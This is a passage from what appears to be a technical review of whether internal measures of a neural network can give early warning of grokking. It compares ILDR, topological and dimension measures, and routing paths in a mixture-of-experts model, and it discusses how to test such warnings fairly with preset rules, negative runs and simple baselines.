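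The alarm also depends on the sample size. Even if the features were unrelated to the classes, the ratio would be about 2/(n − 1) with n examples per class. This baseline is 0.14 for 1,500 examples in 97 classes, but would be 0.03 with all the test pairs. The same real separation would then be a larger multiple of the baseline, so the alarm would fire earlier.

ILDR requires labelled test data, so anyone who can compute it can also compute the test loss, but Golwala does not compare the two. In five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the ILDR alarm was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, against about 1% by chance. An alarm set at 5% test accuracy might therefore have given almost as much notice as ILDR. The test loss might have given more, as it would have in Power and colleagues' division run. Computing ILDR also takes 25 to 41 times as much computation as a training step. So far there is no evidence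 that ILDR works better than the test loss, and without runs that fail to grok, its false-alarm rate is unknown.

The reported 18.6% saving from stopping early is also less useful because four of the five networks would have stopped with less than 40% test accuracy.

Golwala also changed the training settings when the alarm fired, using three seeds. Raising the learning rate fivefold, the weight decay threefold, or both moved the mean onset from step 5,567 to between steps 4,900 and 5,000. Cutting the weight decay to a tenth delayed it to step 16,267. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented grokking within 20,000 steps in two of the three runs.

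Golwala calls this suggestive evidence that ILDR tracks a condition underlying generalization. But the experiment has the same flaw as Sivasankar's, because it changes settings that affect the speed of grokking anyway. Making the same changes at a fixed step would show whether the alarm comes at a useful moment. The speed-ups are also small compared with the variation between runs. With the usual settings, seed 42 grokked at step 5,000 in one experiment and step 6,400 in another.

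### Loops and dimensions

If a network arranges numbers on circles, its embeddings should form a loop. Tang and colleagues looked for one with persistent homology. They treat each number's embedding as a point, connect points within a distance ε of each other, and fill in every triangle whose sides are all connected. As ε grows, loops appear and are later filled in. A loop's persistence is the value of ε at which it is filled in minus the value at which it appears. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the loop appears at 1 and is filled in at about 1.41, when the diagonals connect, so its persistence is about 0.41.

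In transformers trained on addition modulo 197, the longest-lived loop had a persistence near 0.08 throughout memorization and 0.20 to 0.25 after grokking. Test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps, or two checkpoints, before the topology did. In multilayer perceptrons, the two changed at about the same time. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* also reports a sharp rise in persistence at the transition. The loop's persistence therefore changes with or after test accuracy. Truong found a much longer lag for embedding rank and hypothesizes that the two measures reflect different events.

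Tang and colleagues did include negative controls. Transformers with up to 10% of their training labels shuffled still grokked, but those with 20% or more did not within 60,000 steps. The correlation between test accuracy and the persistence of the loop in the embeddings dropped from 0.69–0.80 to 0.08. That drop alone is weak evidence, because almost nothing correlates with an accuracy that barely changes, but persistence also rose less as they shuffled more labels. On MNIST, where the classes have no cyclic order, there was no sharp transition.

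Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions a set of points fills locally, even if the points lie on a curved surface, and it requires no assumption about loops. *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2022) used the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−d) of the points, which is half of them in one dimension and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

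In 16 transformers trained on modular division with different weight decays and shares of training data, the dimension of the final activations dropped suddenly as test accuracy rose. The brief rise in dimension that Truong cites came just before the drop, and only in some runs with little training data. Detecting the rise needs no test labels, but it comes at the onset of grokking, and an alarm triggered by the drop would be late in those runs.

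The lowest dimension averaged 8.5 in runs that grokked and 16.2 in runs that did not. The difference separates finished runs well, but the two groups had different settings. Brown and colleagues found that stronger weight decay by itself lowers the dimension in image networks.

*How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports a different order, in which the dimensionality of hidden representations collapses before generalization in every task and architecture studied. A penalty on this dimensionality could speed up, delay or prevent grokking. The two results need not conflict, because dimensionality, like matrix rank, can start to fall before the onset and still fall fastest at the onset.

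### Routing paths in a language model

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* tests feature measures outside small arithmetic tasks, using ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each input. The sequence of experts used from layer to layer is the input's path.

The first measure is the edit distance between the paths of two training examples, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one path into the other. The second measures how smoothly a single path moves from one layer to the next. Both use only training data. The edit distance rose as the model memorized examples and then fell, except in the last layer, where it kept rising. Paths became smoother after the training loss levelled off.

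Across mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge, edit distance had correlations of −0.93 to −0.98 with benchmark accuracy, and path smoothness had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But these correlations cover only the period after accuracy has begun its sustained rise, so they can't show advance notice. They also appear to rest on very few checkpoints, because the reported rank correlations of 0.9487, 0.9747 and 0.9856 are exactly what four, five and six checkpoints give when two of them tie and the rest are in perfect order. With so few checkpoints, almost any quantity that changes steadily would correlate with accuracy as strongly.

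The method also identifies memorized examples partly by comparing their loss with its value at the final checkpoint, so monitoring during training would need another rule. The paths may still help track generalization without benchmarks, but only in mixture-of-experts models.

### What does the earlier notice cost?

| Measure | What one must know or have | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | The finished network's key frequencies | Up to 8,000 steps before the test loss falls |
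| Shared frequencies | Every answer, and a suitable way to order them | Often before the onset, but a poor guide to its date |
| ILDR | Labelled test examples | Usually 400 to 3,400 steps before the onset |
| Distance between consecutive numbers | The order of the numbers | With the test loss |
| Loop persistence | That the task is cyclic | With test accuracy, or about 1,000 steps after |
| Intrinsic dimension | Inputs only | Mostly with test accuracy |
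| Routing paths | Training examples and a model with experts | Tested only once accuracy was rising |

The measures that most clearly give early notice of grokking require either a finished solution or the test labels. A measure that uses neither can give false alarms, as Howe found with a label-free search for periodic hidden units.

Sivasankar's revision is the most direct test of how much knowledge of the task helps. Modular multiplication becomes addition of exponents if one writes each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The first version averaged the neurons' outputs over pairs with the same sum, although the correct answer was the product, and found synchronization 10,000 steps after the onset. The revision averages over pairs with the same product and compares different orderings of the answers.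 In 18 to 20 of 20 runs modulo 97, depending on the alarm rule, the signal appeared earlier when the answers were ordered by exponent than when they were in their natural order.

The benefit was less consistent on other tasks. For permutations of five objects, a description based on the mathematics of the task gave an earlier signal than the dataset's own order in 11 to 19 of 20 runs. For the symmetries of a regular polygon, it gave no consistent advantage.

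## How can a claim of early warning be tested?

Nearly all the lead times in the studies above come from finished runs. The researchers could see when each network had generalized before they decided how to smooth a measure, where to set its threshold and which runs to count. A fair test takes those choices away:

1. Write down the onset rule and the alarm rule before looking at the test runs.
2. At each step, give the alarm only the readings recorded up to that step.
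3. Include runs that memorize their training data and never generalize.
4. Report the lead time together with the share of those runs in which the alarm fires.
5. Score simple baselines, such as the test loss and the number of steps elapsed, in the same way.
6. Repeat the test on new seeds and then on new settings, without readjusting anything.

Howe scores forecasts in a similar way. Each forecaster may give one alarm per run. An alarm after the event is given a lead time of zero, and giving no alarm in a run that generalizes counts as a miss.

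The rule that defines when grokking begins can affect the measured lead more than the choice of complexity measure does. In one of Xu's Dyck runs, at a high learning rate, the commutator alarm fired at step 900. Test accuracy did not stay above 98% for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900, so Xu records a lead of 11,000 steps. But accuracy first crossed 98% at step 900, so a rule based on the first crossing gives a lead of zero. Because both rules are defensible, researchers need to choose one before they see the results.

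Researchers also need to decide in advance how they will choose runs. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) screened 1,000 runs, of which 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy. From these, it kept the runs that took at least 5,000 steps to go from 99% training accuracy to 60% test accuracy, and in which test accuracy then climbed from 55% to 75% in under 1,000 steps. Of the 105 runs left, the main analysis used the first 30. This selection suits the paper's aim of studying a sharp transition, but it would badly bias a test of early warning, because any signal that appeared with memorization would automatically precede 60% test accuracy by at least 5,000 steps.

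### Readings borrowed from the future

Smoothing is the easiest way to create a lead by accident. Suppose a measure stays at 0 and jumps to 1 at step 12,000, with a reading every 250 steps. A centred five-point average replaces each reading with the mean of that reading, the two before it and the two after it. The average starts to rise at step 11,500, because it already includes the reading from step 12,000.

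Mehendale and Chopra tested their method on an artificial jump like this one, and it placed the jump 500 steps early. This error barely weakens their conclusion, because it can only shorten the lag they report for effective rank, but it would add 500 steps to a claimed lead. Averaging only current and past readings avoids this error but delays the alarm.

Rules that require a signal to last can have the same flaw. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) uses a stricter version of the synchronization rule that dates the signal to the first of six consecutive checkpoints above the threshold. Someone watching the run could confirm the signal only at the sixth checkpoint, 500 steps later.

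Dividing a measure by its own maximum over the run is more misleading. Suppose two runs both give readings of 10 at step 1,000 and 20 at step 5,000. The first later groks and its readings peak at 100, while the second never groks and its readings peak at 25. After the division, the readings at step 5,000 are 0.2 and 0.8. The normalized curves would differ long before the onset, even though the raw readings were identical through step 5,000.

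The same mistake can also change the date assigned to the event. Howe at first dated events to the step at which a score reached half of its maximum for that run, and this failed twice. In one language model, the cause was an outlier late in training. If an outlier is more than twice the usual level, half the maximum is higher than every other score in the run, so the event is dated to the outlier and every earlier signal appears to precede it by a long time. Howe replaced the rule with absolute thresholds.

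Aligning curves at the onset causes a third problem. Wang plots the avalanche dimension against (epoch − g)/g, where g is the epoch at which that network grokked. Since g ranged from 29 to 3,000, a value of −0.5 means about epoch 15 in the fastest network and epoch 1,500 in the slowest. The plot can show that a measure changes around the transition, but someone watching a run doesn't know g, so they can't place the run on this axis. Any quantity that grows steadily, including the step counter, also rises before every onset on such a plot. Runs that never generalize have no g, so they can't appear on it.

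### How many negative runs are enough?

Howe distinguishes negative runs by why they failed. Some would have generalized with more training, so an alarm in one of these may be correct. Others have learned a structure that doesn't generalize. Howe also builds runs in which the ability cannot form, for example by removing the part of the training data that teaches it. These give the clearest count of false alarms, because more training would not change the outcome.

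A perfect record over a few negative runs is weak evidence. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of a 95% two-sided interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%, so

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

| Negative runs, none with a false alarm | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 7 | 41% |
| 12 | 26% |
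| 33 | 11% |
| 72 | 5% |

Wang and colleagues' main test had 12 negative runs, and their detector raised false alarms in six of them. Even a detector that raised none could not have shown that its false-alarm rate was below 26%. Howe allows false alarms in at most 5% of negative runs and requires at least five such runs on each side of every split, after an earlier threshold turned out to depend on a single negative run. With five runs, a detector must raise no false alarms to meet the 5% limit, and its true rate could still be about one in two.

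A given false-alarm rate matters more when grokking is rare. Of the 1,000 screened runs above, 177 generalized. An alarm that caught all 177 and also fired in 26% of the other 823 would give 214 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be wrong. If it fired in only 5% of those 823, it would give about 41 false alarms, and about four in five of its alarms would be right.

### What a clock can do

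The simplest baseline is elapsed time. Mehendale and Chopra set aside 15 transformer seeds to confirm their results, and all 15 grokked. On those seeds, an alarm that always went off at step 5,000 would have had a median lead of 5,250 steps.

Detecting memorization takes nearly as little computation. In Sivasankar's 179 grokking runs, memorization preceded the onset of grokking by a wider margin, on average, than any of the synchronization signals. It could not predict which seed would grok first, because all runs on a given task memorized at the same checkpoint. A more elaborate measure could therefore improve on memorization by predicting the order in which seeds grok, but synchronization barely did so.

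Ranking alone isn't enough either, because a signal that fires exactly when each network generalizes ranks the runs perfectly but gives no advance warning. Howe therefore reports ranking and lead together. Where test labels exist, the test loss should be scored the same way, since it often starts to improve well before accuracy does.

### A search through 63 detectors

Mehendale and Chopra looked for a warning sign that needs no test labels. One candidate was the periodicity of the weights, since a network that adds by combining waves has weights that rise and fall regularly from one number to the next. They measured it by applying a Fourier transform to each hidden unit's weights, scaling the result so that the squared magnitudes add up to 1, and summing the fourth powers of the magnitudes. A single cosine wave has two components, each with a squared magnitude of ½, so the sum is ¼ + ¼ =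 ½. Unstructured weights give 0.02 to 0.03. In the transformer, they applied the same calculation to the embedding.

An alarm fires when a measure rises more than three standard deviations above its average during a baseline window at the start of training. They also tested the gradient norm, which is the overall steepness of the loss at the current weights. Some of the results were:

| Network and measure | Baseline window, in steps | Early alarms in grokking runs | False alarms | Median lead, in steps |
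|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, periodicity | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| Transformer, periodicity | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| Perceptron, gradient norm | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| Perceptron, gradient norm | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Perceptron, gradient norm | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |

The periodicity measure gave a false alarm in every run that never generalized. In the perceptrons, its alarm usually came at the first reading after the window closed, so the length of the window determined the lead time. In the transformers, its median lead time did not exceed that of the plain clock on the other set of seeds.

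Of 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold on the perceptrons, only the gradient norm with a 5,000-step window gave early warning in all 15 runs without a false alarm. Mehendale and Chopra call this result exploratory because they tried so many combinations. If 63 useless rules each had an independent 5% chance of passing a test, about three would pass on average, and there would be a 96% chance of at least one passing. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here would lower it from 5% to 0.08%. Mehendale and Chopra applied the correction to nine of their tests on the timing and size of compression, and one result with p = 0.013 was no longer significant.

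Luck with individual seeds is unlikely to explain 15 successes out of 15 and no false alarms in five. A rule that fired at random in three-quarters of all runs would match that record about once in 77,000 attempts. But the seeds are not very independent evidence, because these perceptrons all grokked at nearly the same time (standard deviation 297 steps). A window that works for one therefore works for the others, and trying several windows gives more chances to find one that does. Halving or doubling the successful window ruined the alarm.

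The alarm also came at around step 10,000, when average test accuracy was already 37%. Memorization came earlier, about 3,500 steps before the onset. The five negative runs, which had random labels, reached 90% training accuracy and ended at 84%. If none of them reached 99% in between, an alarm set at 99% training accuracy would have matched the gradient norm's perfect record and given about 1,000 more steps of warning. In that case, these runs also never memorized their data by the study's own definition, so they can't be used to test how the gradient norm behaves on a long plateau. The obvious next test is to apply the rule, unchanged, to perceptrons that memorize real sums and then fail to generalize.

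### Forecasts over 466 runs

Howe applied stricter scoring to 466 grokking runs, which included transformers on modular arithmetic and perceptrons on MNIST with enlarged starting weights. Some runs held the weight norm fixed or encouraged particular internal features, and these interventions changed the time of grokking by up to a factor of 100.

When only the seeds were new, a forecaster that combined several features gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. It raised no alarms in runs that had learned a structure that could not generalize. Howe then froze the rule and trained more runs, including some at a norm level not used to develop the forecaster. The median lead in these runs was 18,000 steps, well above the preset target of 5,200.

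The 10,400-step result comes from MNIST, so it is subject to the weaknesses that Chou and colleagues found in that setup. On modular arithmetic, no forecaster could keep false alarms within 5%. The negative runs on that task included networks that had formed the relevant structure but were blocked from generalizing. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before the onset of grokking.

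Forecasts based on the weight norm failed when conditions changed. Howe fitted several forecasters to ordinary MNIST runs and applied them to runs with interventions. The median lead of the norm forecast dropped to zero because the interventions held the norm at levels where ordinary networks never generalize. The combined forecaster also failed because it relied on the norm to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe of what the network had learned kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it gave too many false alarms on other sets of runs.

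This probe worked better when Howe also required the norm to lie in a range where earlier studies had found generalization possible. It then kept a median lead of 12,400 steps under the same interventions. Because the range came from earlier work rather than from fitting these runs, it did not depend on how the norm behaves in ordinary training. Fitted thresholds did not transfer between MNIST and modular arithmetic in either direction.

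The most impressive result, the label-free spectral probe's 34,200-step lead, failed a second test with rules fixed in advance. The probe gave warnings in new runs that could not generalize, and analysis of individual runs showed that it had mostly been detecting the interventions. Because the interventions also changed when grokking occurred, a probe that detected them could appear to forecast grokking.

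The other half of Howe's study is about language models learning induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. In 30 small transformers with identical settings, the time at which attention to the previous token formed predicted the order in which the models learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 steps. A training-loss rule ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. In an artificial language where attention to the previous token was useful for other reasons, this signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Requiring an early behavioural sign at the same time removed those false alarms.

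### Checking a reading taken at the onset

A measure may also be read at the onset to describe the network that training will eventually produce. Truong's July 2026 audit checks whether such a reading can be trusted. It needs the measure and test accuracy over time, from runs at several settings, and applies these checks:

1. Date the onset and the settling of the measure separately. By default, the measure has settled once it has completed 90% of its fall from the onset to its final level.
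2. If a run ends before the measure settles, flag it as too short instead of assigning it a date.
3. Before comparing settings, set aside any in which the network never fully generalizes or the measure never really falls.
4. Check that the final level is itself stable. In some of Truong's perceptrons, the effective rank levelled off near 22 and much later collapsed to about 4.
5. If fewer than two usable settings remain, describe the data and draw no conclusion about timing across settings.
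6. If the correlation across settings is undefined, for instance because of ties, make no claim about the order.

Truong tests the software on nine invented cases, each with an expected verdict and a reason for it. These tests exposed a faulty version that reported a shared timetable for generalization and compression even though the correlation used for that verdict was undefined. A small sample also misled Truong on addition, where the settling time at first had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the level at which the norm was held. With nine levels, the correlation was 0.29.

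The audit can detect a reading that is still changing, but it can't guarantee that a stable one will remain so. It also works only after the onset and needs the measure's final level, so passing it does not show that a measure gives early warning.

### Predicting grokking and causing it

A measure can predict grokking without influencing it. Weight decay is a likely common cause, because it shrinks the weights, erases weak directions and usually makes generalization happen earlier. Suppose doubling the weight decay moves a fall in some measure from step 2,000 to step 1,000, and the onset of grokking from step 10,000 to step 5,000. In both runs, multiplying the step of the fall by five gives the step of the onset, even if the measure has no effect on generalization. Comparing seeds at the same weight decay removes this common cause, although differences in the starting weights could still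 affect both the measure and the onset.

Statistical tests of timing don't solve the problem. Mehendale and Chopra used the Granger test, which checks whether past changes in one series help predict another beyond what its own past predicts. In all 15 perceptrons, changes in test accuracy helped predict changes in effective rank, while the reverse held in at most six. But test accuracy was 100% for most of the run, so they note that the test adds little beyond showing which of the two changed first.

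In experiments with a fixed norm, Truong and colleagues showed that a real cause can also be a poor predictor. Howe's norm forecasts failed for a related reason.

Interventions are better evidence of causation, provided they change only what they are meant to change. Splitting a matrix into two factors to limit its rank also changes how the optimizer updates it, so Mehendale and Chopra needed a control that split the matrix without limiting its rank.

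Xu's experiments on SCAN suggest a similar side effect. Removing the part of the gradient outside the main directions of weight movement, as Xu had done on modular arithmetic, delayed grokking to about step 28,500. Only penalizing that part prevented grokking within the training budget. If the size of that part were all that mattered, removing it should have delayed grokking at least as much as penalizing it, so the penalty probably interfered with training in some other way. A penalty of similar strength on a different part of the gradient would be a useful control.

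Taking a measurement can interfere with training. Wang's avalanche probe could alter the gradients that the network trained on, rotating them by about 30 degrees. Wang ran controls that computed the avalanches on copies of the gradients, so the probe did not affect training. The avalanche dimension differed by up to 0.14 between the two versions, compared with a total change of 0.20 across the onset. Wang still considers the result stable.
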